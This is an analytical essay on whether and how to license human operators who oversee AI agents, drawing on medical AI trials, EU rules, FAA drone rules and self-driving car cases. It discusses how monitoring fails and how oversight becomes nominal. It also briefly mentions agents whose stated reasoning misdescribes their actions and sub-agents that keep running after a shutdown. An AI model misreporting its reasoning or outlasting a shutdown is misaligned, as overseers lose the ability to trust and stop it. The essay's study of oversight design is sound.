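The Swedish trial is the better evidence about care because it followed real patients through a screening programme. It justifies giving radiologists this AI but not requiring a radiologist to work with it, because the trial didn't test what the AI would have found alone. A regulator deciding whether to keep a human operator needs a comparison between the AI alone and the AI with a human, which neither study made.

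### The argument that human checking will make care worse

In their August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI now matches or beats physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease. From this and the 2024 meta-analysis, they conclude that human checking will soon worsen care in these tasks. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

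Two of the four have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that his son Neal runs, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes. Both companies could benefit if regulators stopped requiring physicians. This is a good reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

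The American Medical Association (AMA), whose members also have an interest in the outcome, rejects the conclusion. In June 2026 it adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and not make decisions autonomously. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. According to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, physicians remain responsible for weighing evidence, risks and each patient's goals under the framework the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society in August.

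Whyte's reply is a reason to measure more than diagnostic accuracy, because a physician may learn that a patient cannot afford a drug or would rather live with the symptoms than the side effects. But the reply doesn't address the claim that physicians who check a better machine will do more harm than good. That claim could be true for a task as narrow as renewing a prescription, even if medicine as a whole needs physicians.

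The evidence that AI outperforms doctors comes mostly from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. In one study it cites, physicians judged Google's AMIE system better than doctors across 159 simulated consultations. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists, who saw only 302 of the cases. At least one trial has involved real patients. In that trial, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and more than 56 days with standard care. Because the trial compared the AI with standard care, it provides little evidence about the effect of having a person check the AI's doses.

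According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the claim "remains unproven" without real-world studies. Emanuel replied that gaps in regulation, liability and payment rules discourage such studies. He has a point, since nobody can observe an AI working alone where the law forbids it. But this only justifies letting researchers run a trial while the operator requirement otherwise stays in place.

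The meta-analysis may also not apply to trained operators. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on hard medical reasoning, but notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI. Practice might teach people when to trust it, but it might also make them complacent, so a trial should include operators with months of experience.

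### Average accuracy and rare severe errors

Emanuel's reasoning about overrides is easiest to see with numbers. Keep p (the share of actions that are wrong) and q (the chance that the operator stops a wrong one) from the earlier test for prior approval, and let f be the chance that the operator blocks a correct action. The operator increases the share of correct outcomes only if

p × q > (1 − p) × f

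If 1% of the agent's renewals are wrong and a physician catches 70% of those errors, the physician improves accuracy only if they block fewer than about 1 in 140 correct renewals. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are wrong, the limit becomes about 1 in 1,400. Few reviewers are likely to be that careful, so Emanuel is probably right that human checking will eventually lower the accuracy of a very good agent.

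But accuracy counts every error equally, and some errors harm patients more than others. Suppose the better agent handles 100,000 renewals and gets 100 wrong. The physician catches 70 of these but also blocks 0.5% of the correct ones, or about 500, so the number of wrong outcomes rises from 100 to about 530. If the blocked renewals are for a cholesterol drug and arrive two days late, while a few of the 70 errors would have been fatal, the physician has saved lives despite lowering accuracy. But if the blocked renewals are for a blood thinner, some of those 500 patients could have a stroke while they wait.

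The comparison therefore has to weigh the harm on both sides. With K as the average harm from blocking a correct action, the earlier test becomes

p × q × H > (1 − p) × f × K + c + d

where H is still the average harm that stopping an error prevents, c the cost of a review and d the cost of the ordinary delay. The essay's evidence bears mainly on p. It contains much less about q for the worst errors, which may be higher than average if a dangerous dose looks obviously odd, or lower if the agent fails in ways no physician expects. The average effects in the meta-analyses can't settle this either, because a handful of fatal mistakes barely changes an average score.

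### The moral crumple zone

An operator who cannot prevent an accident can still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the company that designed the system. Htin cites the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where prosecutors charged the safety driver of a self-driving Uber with negligent homicide while Uber settled with the victim's family.

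The Tempe driver was partly to blame, because she was streaming a television show. But Uber had assigned her to watch passively for hours, which Mackworth's experiment suggests people do badly. A licence could leave an operator in that job worse off, because the public would assume that a qualified person had been in control.

The threat of blame also distorts the operator's decisions. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to a needless biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to document why and faces liability if the tool was right. Many physicians would order the biopsy. Stricter liability might make operators look more carefully, but it can also make agreeing with the machine the safest choice for them.

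Utah's promise not to discipline a physician who is only the named prescriber avoids this unfairness, but it leaves less reason to name a physician. It would be better to hold operators responsible only for errors that a competent operator could have caught with the time and information available. Courts and licensing boards usually have to judge this afterwards, when the error looks obvious. Trials would give them better evidence by measuring how often trained operators catch a certain kind of error under normal working conditions. If nine in ten catch it, missing it may be negligent, but if only one in ten does, the fault lies with the company that relied on them.

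### A trial that a regulator could run

For prescription renewals, a regulator could randomly assign patients' requests to one of three arms: the agent acts alone, a physician must approve each of the agent's renewals, or a physician handles the request without AI. Independent reviewers who don't know which arm a case came from would judge each decision and how much harm any error could have done.

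Some researchers would leave out the AI-only arm. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That is the right question for a hospital that has to keep its physicians anyway. But a regulator deciding whether to keep the operator needs to know what the operator adds, and a trial can't show that without an AI-only arm.

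The AI-only arm needs a legal waiver and some protection for patients. It could start with lower-risk drugs such as atorvastatin. For apixaban, which is riskier, a clinician outside the trial could check each order before the pharmacy fills it, while the researchers score the agent on its original decisions. This would show how often the agent errs with apixaban, but not what happens to patients when nobody corrects it.

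A good agent makes too few errors to show quickly how well physicians catch them, so the researchers should plant some. They would invent patients, make the agent appear to approve a wrong renewal and make sure that no pharmacy received the order. Some planted errors should copy mistakes the agent has made, and some should be severe. The researchers should also plant renewals that look odd but are correct, to measure how often physicians block those. Similarly, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

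Planted errors have to be rare, or the trial will measure how physicians behave when they expect trouble. If researchers plant one error per 200 renewals and ten physicians each review 160 renewals a day, the physicians will have seen 104 planted errors after 13 working days. If they catch 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, or somewhat more because the same ten people made all the decisions. That is precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 30%. A 13-day trial is too short to show whether attention fades over months, so the company should keep planting errors afterward. Physicians who know about the practice may also stay more alert.

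The trial should also match other real working conditions, such as shift length and the time allowed per case. The researchers could assign some reviews to trained staff without a medical licence. If these staff catch as many errors as the physicians and block no more correct renewals, the regulator has a reason to require a human operator but not a medical licence. Htin favours systems that make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and the researchers could try this with half the operators.

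| Result | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The agent with an operator causes less harm than the agent alone | Keep the operator if the difference is worth the cost and delay |
| The two do equally well, and both do better than the professional | End prior approval, or give the operator only the doubtful cases |
| The agent with an operator does worse than the agent alone | Find out which overrides caused the harm, and restrict them or end prior approval |
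| The professional alone causes the least harm | Keep the agent out of this task |

The second row needs care because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The regulator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and recruit enough patients to detect it.

Planting an error in a live power-line switching system could kill a worker, so the researchers would have to use the simulators that grid operators train on. The results would be less certain because people in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt.

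## Defining the operator's duties, workload and licence

A trial measures how well operators do under the trial's conditions. If physicians caught 70% of wrong renewals with three minutes per case and the patient's history on screen, a company that allows 30 seconds and shows a two-line summary can't expect the same result. A regulator that relies on a trial therefore has to require the same conditions in the operator's job.

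### What the operator sees and approves

An operator needs enough information to disagree with the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in the loop. This is hard because an agent produces a long and varied stream of information, and users often cannot keep up. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to keep approval requests short and to include the risk of the action or a confidence score.

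A short request is easier to read, but one written by the agent can omit a fact the agent overlooked. A prescription-renewal agent that missed a decline in the patient's kidney function will not mention it in the summary. The agent's stated reasoning may not help either, since IMDA warns that it may not accurately describe what the agent did. The operator should also be able to open the prescription history and the patient's own answers, which the agent did not write.

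IMDA recommends that a human approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour in advance, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. One approval can cover several actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. At Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, the human resources director decides before each payroll run which records the agent may use and how much it may pay out in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Standing permission saves time but makes the operator answerable for actions they never saw, so a regulator should allow it only where something other than the agent enforces the limits.

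Requiring approval more often can make oversight less safe, because routine requests use up attention that a dangerous one needs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found this in a model of a reviewer who tires. The result wasn't tested on people, so a regulator can't use it to decide how many requests are too many. By contrast, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. That is feasible in the guide's example of a doctor who checks proposed insulin doses, but with a large fleet of agents it could cause the fatigue that the model describes.

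### Response time and the power to stop the agent

An operator's answer is useful only while somebody can still prevent or undo the action. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, compares the length of this period with the expected wait for an operator. If the wait is longer, the company has to add operators, send them fewer cases or block the action. When nobody can answer in time, the software refuses the action. IMDA also recommends refusing by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

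The rule should set a default for each kind of action. Refusal is sensible for a payment but can be dangerous for a patient about to run out of apixaban, a blood thinner. The agent could instead pass that patient's case to an on-call physician, and a pharmacist could supply a few days' tablets where the law allows it.

The operator should also be able to stop the agent without asking the employer. Stopping costs the company money, and an operator who needs a manager's consent may get it too late or not at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that reviewers have authority to stop an agent, cancel its access to tools, reverse actions that have not yet taken effect and switch to manual operation. A regulator would also need to protect from dismissal any operator who stops the agent in good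 faith. An overcautious operator could cut off a service that thousands of patients use, so a second operator should review each stop quickly and decide whether to restart.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might fail with AI agents, and that some actions may be impossible to reverse. An agent may also have started other agents, which can keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal reach all of them and that each have a time limit in case the signal doesn't reach it. In power-line switching, stopping halfway through a plan could be dangerous, so the company has to define a safe stopping point for each step.

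### Records and liability

For each case, the company should record the agent's proposal and the operator's final action, as AESIA recommends, along with what the operator saw and how long the decision took. The record should also show how many cases were waiting, since a queue of 40 could help explain why an operator missed an error.

These records help show who was at fault when an error gets through. An operator who ignored a clear warning should answer for it. The company should be liable if it gave the operator too many cases, and the developer should be liable if the software hid the relevant fact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the human who is legally responsible for them, and that the problem is worst when one person answers for many agents. A licensed operator should therefore have a right to refuse more agents, and arguably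 a duty to do so above a set limit.

### What the licence should test

A physician who reviews prescription renewals can recognise that a dose is too high for someone with failing kidneys, and someone who knows how the agent fails may recognise that it used an outdated guideline. IMDA recommends both kinds of knowledge. Its framework notes that people who use agents to write software may lack the engineering skill to judge the result. It also describes X0PA, a recruitment software company that trains recruiters to expect mistakes about applicants with unusual careers.

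In medicine, professional knowledge is probably more important than knowledge of the agent's failures, because the operator has to know what a correct prescription looks like. But it isn't enough, since even very experienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms. Knowledge of failures also goes out of date faster, because a new version of the agent may make different mistakes. A regulator that adds the oversight duty to an existing licence should therefore also require training in overseeing agents and a test on the particular agent, repeated after major updates. Reactor operators already take exams specific to their plant. Where no suitable profession exists, as in ordinary purchasing, the regulator would have to rely mainly on the test on the agent.

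That test should include practice cases as well as questions. AESIA describes a "forced error" mode in which the software proposes a deliberate error, such as an insulin dose that doesn't fit the patient's blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. A test with few planted errors would be unreliable. With ten errors and a pass mark of seven, about one in six candidates who normally catch only half of errors would pass by luck. With 40 errors and a pass mark of 28, about one in 100 would. The test also needs unusual but correct cases, or candidates could pass by rejecting everything.

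The evidence that exams, simulators and renewal improve performance is uneven and comes mostly from medicine. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet et al., 2014) found that doctors who scored higher on a US licensing exam had lower death rates among their hospital patients. This suggests that an exam can identify better doctors, but it doesn't show that preparing for the exam improves them. The evidence for simulator practice is stronger. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala et al., 2011) pooled several hundred studies and found that, compared with no training, simulation led to large gains in skill and moderate benefits for patients.

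The case for periodic renewal is weaker. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared internists who had to renew their certificates with internists whose certificates never expired, and found no significant difference on ten measures of care (*Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification and Ambulatory Patient Care Quality*, 2014). Renewal might matter more for operators of agents, because agents change faster than internal medicine does, but that would need evidence.

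*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment closer to the operator's job. In it, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not eliminate over-reliance. This small laboratory study provides modest support for forced errors.

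### How many agents one operator can oversee

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent raises 6 cases in an 8-hour shift, and each case takes an operator 4 minutes, for a total of 24,000 minutes of work. An operator who is busy 70% of the time spends 336 minutes on cases, so the company needs 72 operators, or one for about every 14 agents. If the agents raise half as many cases, the company needs 36 operators, and the span of control (the number of agents per operator) doubles to about 28.

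Agents may refer fewer cases to operators because the agents have improved, or because the company has told them to ask less often. Either change saves the company the same amount of money. Before letting each operator supervise more agents, a regulator should check how many errors now get past both the agents and the operators.

Even if the improvement is real, the smaller team is more fragile. Suppose an error in a shared drug database makes 5% of the agents raise a case at once. The table shows what happens to those 50 cases if operators take them before any new routine cases.

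| | 6 cases per agent | 3 cases per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, each busy 70% of the time | 72 | 36 |
| Operators free when the fault occurs | 22 | 11 |
| Wait for the last of the 50 cases, at 4 minutes a case | About 2 minutes | About 4.5 minutes |
| Wait for the last of the 50 cases, at 12 minutes a case | About 2 minutes | About 12.5 minutes |
| Operators needed to answer all 50 at once | 100 | 75 |

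An unfamiliar fault may well take 12 minutes instead of 4. In the smaller team, every operator would then be working on the fault, and nobody would open a routine case for 12 minutes. Both teams are equally busy on an average day, but halving the routine work halves the number of operators while the number of agents that share the database stays the same. Average workload is therefore the wrong basis for a span of control.

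A fixed ratio also misleads small companies. *SARC* uses a standard formula for the average wait when cases arrive independently of one another:

W = P / (n × μ − λ)

n is the number of operators, μ the number of cases one operator can finish per minute, λ the number that arrive per minute and P the chance that a new case has to wait. One operator with 14 agents receives 0.175 cases a minute and can finish 0.25, so the operator is busy 70% of the time. P is therefore 0.7, and the average wait is about 9 minutes. In a team of 72 operators with 14 agents each, a routine case would hardly ever wait, because somebody is nearly always free.

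Instead of a ratio, the regulator could set a maximum response time and require the company to meet it in a drill where a stated share of agents raise cases at the same time. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the load exceeded that limit, the company would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Where pausing is safe, it also helps to let one operator pause every agent with the same fault, so that 50 urgent cases need only one decision.

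### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it does not require a licensed operator. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them in a safe state. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

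The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the operating company, which the Act calls the "deployer". The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also keep automatic logs for at least six months and suspend a system when it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. Six months is short for medicine, where a patient may sue years later. The article does not require an exam or limit how many systems one person may oversee, and it leaves companies free to organise their own staff. Other national and EU laws still apply, so a country that requires a physician for a task can continue to do so.

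As of December 2026, these duties do not apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The sensitive uses include critical infrastructure and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A system already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the oversight rules for years by launching a system before they start and making no significant changes to its design.

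The current duty is weaker. Companies must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but under the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee any individual's level of it. There is also no agreed technical standard for competent oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems was finished, and it concerns quality management.

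### Signs that oversight is only nominal

Companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It recommends evidence of who reviews the system, what they may decide, what should make them intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even with complete paperwork, operators may not really be reviewing cases. For example, an operator who approves each renewal in five seconds would finish a day's 160 cases in about 13 minutes.

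| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval within seconds | The cases are simple | Compare with the time needed to read the record |
| Near-total acceptance | The agent is rarely wrong | Plant errors and see whether the operator rejects them |
| Missed planted errors | Bad luck, or unusually hard errors | Repeat the test and compare with other operators |
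| Staff cannot say when they last intervened | They have had no reason to | Check the log and ask them to stop the agent in a drill |

IMDA treats low rejection rates and short response times as warning signs, and recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These measures are easy to collect but also easy to misread. If an agent gets 1% of renewals wrong, a perfect reviewer accepts 99%, and operators can learn to wait a minute before they click. Results on planted errors are harder to fake. An operator who normally catches 70% of planted errors would miss all five in a set of five only about once in 400 sets.

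AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because an error in a live system could cause real harm. Reid and colleagues would insert them into the approvals that reviewers handle at work. AESIA's restriction suits power lines, but prescription reviewers can be tested live safely by using an invented patient.

Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing the errors reviewers catch when they have plenty of time with those they catch under their normal load. If operators find the errors only when they have plenty of time, the company needs more operators or fewer agents. If they miss the errors either way, a smaller workload won't help, and the regulator should look at the training, the information on the screen and whether the licence tests the right things.

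## Drones: from certified pilots to approved companies

Until 2016, commercial drone pilots in the United States had to hold a conventional pilot certificate, which people usually earn by learning to fly an aeroplane and which mostly tested the wrong things for flying drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created a less demanding certificate for drones, and in August 2025 it proposed letting companies fly drones out of sight without a certified pilot. These certificates are licences in the sense used so far.

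| Rule | Flights covered | Pilot certificate | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions, before 2016 | Commercial flights approved case by case | Conventional | The pilot and the company with the exemption |
| Part 107, since 2016 | Small drones within the pilot's sight | Remote pilot certificate | The remote pilot |
| Part 107 with a waiver | Small drones beyond the pilot's sight | Remote pilot certificate | The remote pilot and whoever holds the waiver |
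| Part 108, proposed in 2025 | Routine flights beyond sight | None | The operating company |

### How the certificate became lighter

Some skills that aeroplane pilots need, such as landing in a crosswind, are of little use to someone photographing roofs with a small drone. In 2015 the FAA proposed replacing the conventional pilot certificate with a knowledge exam for small-drone operators and requiring no medical certificate, FLYING Magazine reported. The resulting rule, Part 107, took effect in August 2016.

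Part 107 has a written exam but no flying test. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) gives two practical reasons for this. Drones varied too much for one standard test, and there weren't enough examiners to run it. The agency called this a reasonable compromise and did not claim to have shown that flying skill makes no difference. It relied instead on keeping flights fairly safe by limiting them to small drones that fly low, generally away from people and within the pilot's sight.

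The pilot has to see the drone to keep it away from other aircraft, so flying it beyond sight requires a waiver. These waivers became common. A government audit counted 26,870 approvals for flights beyond sight in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146*. The training company Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline company that manages 20 separate waivers to inspect its lines. Over time the conditions in these approvals became more alike, and the FAA says it generally writes a rule when that happens.

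### What Part 108 would require

Under Part 108, the FAA would license the company. A company would need a permit for lower-risk flights or an operating certificate for higher-risk ones, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight"). The FAA could issue permits quickly, but they would limit the size of the fleet and the weight of each drone. A package delivery permit, for example, would cover up to 100 drones weighing no more than 55 pounds each. An operating certificate would allow larger fleets and heavier drones, but the FAA would review the company more thoroughly and require a training programme and a formal system for finding and reducing risks.

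The company would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee safety and make sure staff are trained. Flight coordinators would monitor the drones in flight and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, but both would have to pass a government security check.

A coordinator would have much less control than a pilot. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site that reviewed the proposal's preamble, reports that coordinators could send simple commands, such as a change of altitude or heading, but could not steer with a joystick. They would need five hours' experience with that drone model in the previous 12 months. The company, rather than an outside examiner, would decide whether they were competent.

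Some drones might not need a coordinator. The *Concept of Operations* says the role would apply where the aircraft's design calls for it. DroneXL notes that nobody would have to monitor the flight if the manufacturer's instructions did not require a coordinator and the FAA accepted them. The requirement could therefore end for one model and remain for another. This approach is sensible if the FAA examines each model closely, since models will differ in how well they fly without human monitoring.

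The proposal sets no single limit on how many drones one coordinator may oversee. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises the rule as a ban on assigning a coordinator more aircraft than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer would state a ratio of drones to coordinators in its instructions, and the FAA would evaluate plans to fly several drones case by case. Emergencies matter because a sudden storm could cause trouble for every drone at once. A manufacturer can sell more drones if its customers need fewer coordinators, so the FAA shouldn't accept the stated ratio without seeing it tested.

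Part 108 would change who is responsible even more than it changes who needs a certificate. Under Part 107, the remote pilot is responsible for flying safely. Under Part 108, the FAA would hold the company liable for unsafe outcomes, although employees would remain accountable for their own actions. This is fairer to a coordinator who has no joystick and did not choose the staffing level or the software, and it makes them less likely to be blamed for an accident they couldn't prevent. The disadvantage is that a careless coordinator would have no certificate to lose, so if one company dismissed them, another could hire them the next week.

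European Union rules keep more of the requirements on individual pilots. For most flights beyond the pilot's sight, the company needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, and a named remote pilot must meet the authorisation's competency requirements. When the drone flies automatically, the remote pilot monitors it and must be able to intervene. A European regulator can therefore approve the company and still have a say in who supervises the flight.

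### The evidence from waivers and trials

The FAA's main evidence is its experience with approvals. The *Concept of Operations* says that waivers and exemptions "have safely permitted numerous BVLOS operations", including inspections and deliveries, but it gives no flight hours or accident rates for them. The audit's figure of 26,870 counts approvals, not flights or accidents, so it can't be used to calculate an accident rate either.

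Even an excellent safety record would not show that the certificate is unnecessary. Flights under Part 107 waivers had a certified remote pilot, so their record reflects the pilot and the drone together. A regulator has the same difficulty judging an AI agent whose prescriptions a physician has been correcting. To find out what the certificate adds, the FAA could have let some waiver holders use trained but uncertified staff and compared them with certified pilots. Accidents are probably too rare for a quick answer, but the FAA could have tested both groups on the same emergencies in a simulator.

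The FAA also tested drone flights through its Integration Pilot Program from 2017 to 2020, and then through a successor called BEYOND. The first phase of BEYOND ended in 2025 and identified further challenges, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). The second phase will study flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The FAA announced it on 27 August 2026 (*FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration*, AirPro News, 2026), about seven weeks after sending the final version of Part 108 for review. The results of this phase may improve later rules but cannot have shaped that version.

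DroneXL reports that Part 108 would require a manufacturer to fly each drone model for 150 hours without a failure that made it unsafe. If failures occur at random, a model that fails dangerously once every 50 hours on average would have only about a 5% chance of passing. But a model that fails once every 1,000 hours would pass 86% of the time. A company flying 100 of these drones for five hours a day would have a dangerous failure every two days on average. The proposal includes other safeguards, such as backup power and propulsion, so safety wouldn't depend on the test alone. But passing the test is still weak evidence that a large fleet can fly safely with little human help.

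The proposal would at least produce better data later. Companies would have to report each drone's flight hours and events such as loss of control, unplanned landings and property damage above $500. The FAA could then calculate incident rates for each model. If it also recorded the number of drones per coordinator, it could see whether assigning more drones to each coordinator led to more incidents. A regulator of AI agents should collect such data while the licensed operator is still in place, so it has a baseline when it considers removing the requirement.

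### The argument from automation

The FAA's case for dropping the certificate depends more on how it expects drones to work than on this evidence. Pilots of crewed aircraft look out for other aircraft, talk to air traffic control and watch the instruments. The FAA argues that software will increasingly do such work on the drones it has in mind. Commercial UAV News notes that the drone itself would have to avoid other aircraft, and somebody would have to demonstrate and validate that it can. If the software does this well, an exam on how humans do it becomes less useful.

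The FAA also argues that drones and their uses vary too much for one central certificate. It made nearly the same argument in 2016 against a flying test. The argument is convincing for flying skills but less so for airspace rules and emergencies, which every coordinator needs to know about. The FAA already runs a written exam on much of this. It could require coordinators to pass that exam and leave training on the particular drone to the company. This would give the FAA some independent check on coordinators at little cost.

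The FAA considers Part 108 flights riskier than Part 107 flights because the drones can be larger and are more likely to meet other aircraft. Oddly, the current proposal would still require a certificate for the roof photographer but not for somebody supervising deliveries over a town. In the preamble, as DroneXL quotes it, the FAA reasons that Part 107 covers individuals who fly by hand and may not know the rules, so it has to test them. Under Part 108 it would check the company and the aircraft instead. That is reasonable if the checks are strict, but it assumes that companies will train people properly even when training is expensive.

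Political pressure also affected the rule's timing. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and another 16 months to finish it. President Trump's executive order of June 2025 set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule. Neither timetable depended on how safely drones had flown. The FAA published its proposal almost a year late and missed the president's deadline.

### Objections from pilots and drone businesses

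The most heated dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Drones must currently yield to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, a low-flying crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would in some places have to yield to a drone. Drones would still yield near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL (2026) attributes the missed February deadline to this provision.

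Crop-dusting pilots have particular reason to worry because they fly close to the ground. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warned that many of the rule's provisions would "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". According to *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), firefighting and balloon pilots joined AOPA in asking for simpler right-of-way rules and more open data. The Air Line Pilots Association also feared greater risk to crewed aircraft.

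These pilots have an interest in keeping their priority, but their objection also points to a weakness in the case for automation. A remote pilot who can see the sky around a drone can notice a crop duster that isn't broadcasting its position, while a drone that relies on broadcasts can't. Part 108 would require drones to detect such aircraft automatically over the most densely populated areas. In much of the countryside, though, software would replace only part of the remote pilot's job, because the crop duster's pilot would have to spot the small drone and turn away.

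The FAA answers that drones would yield to every aircraft that does broadcast, and that crewed aircraft hardly ever fly in the narrow strips beside power lines and similar structures, where drones would have priority. In response to the criticism, it reopened the comment period in January 2026 for right of way and electronic broadcasting, but in February it refused to extend it. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would communicate and avoid collisions.

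Other critics focused on the people running the flights. Michelle Duquette, a former licensed aircraft dispatcher, asked for more accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions (Duquette, in *Clear Words, Safer Skies*). Dispatchers are a relevant comparison because they hold a licence even though they work from a desk on the ground. An airline dispatcher shares responsibility for a flight, and an operations supervisor would have a similar role.

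Small drone businesses have almost the opposite complaint. Part 108 would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, so a certified pilot inspecting a few miles of fence would need a company approval and an aircraft that meets the new standards. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep a certified remote pilot as the only required role for simple flights under human control, using drones that people already fly under Part 107. This fits the FAA's reasoning rather well. If automation is why the certificate is no longer needed, there is a good case for keeping a route for certified pilots where a human still does the flying.

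### The position in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline, Part 108 was still only a proposal. The FAA had sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July, but the review had not finished (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The rule's contents were not public when the FAA submitted it (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so it was unclear whether the final text kept the operations supervisor and flight coordinator, or still let them work without a pilot certificate.

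Even if the FAA adopts its proposal unchanged, Part 107 will still require a remote pilot certificate for flights within sight. Companies with existing waivers and exemptions would move to Part 108 as those expire. Until the new rule takes effect, a company that wants to fly beyond sight needs individual approval, and if it flies under a Part 107 waiver, it also needs a certified remote pilot.

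## Cars: when the licensed driver can be removed

California already does with cars what the FAA has proposed for drones. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers there with nobody at the wheel. The state gives the company a permit instead of requiring a passenger to have a driving licence. It can withdraw that permission, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and, on freeways only, with Waymo in November 2026.

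### Driver assistance and driverless service

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a licensed driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no human driver within stated limits, such as particular streets or weather, and a level 5 car would have no such limits.

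The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* applies only to systems at level 3 or above. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is level 2, so its owners use it without a special permit and remain legally responsible for the driving.

Driver assistance keeps the licensed driver but changes the job from driving to supervision. An ordinary driving test shows that someone can drive, but it is weak evidence that they will keep watching a car that drives itself well for an hour.

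### When the driver stops watching

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, which left the safety driver as the main protection. The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

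The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The driver had a licence and Uber's training, but Uber did little to check that she did the job. It rarely reviewed footage from the camera pointed at its drivers, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one.

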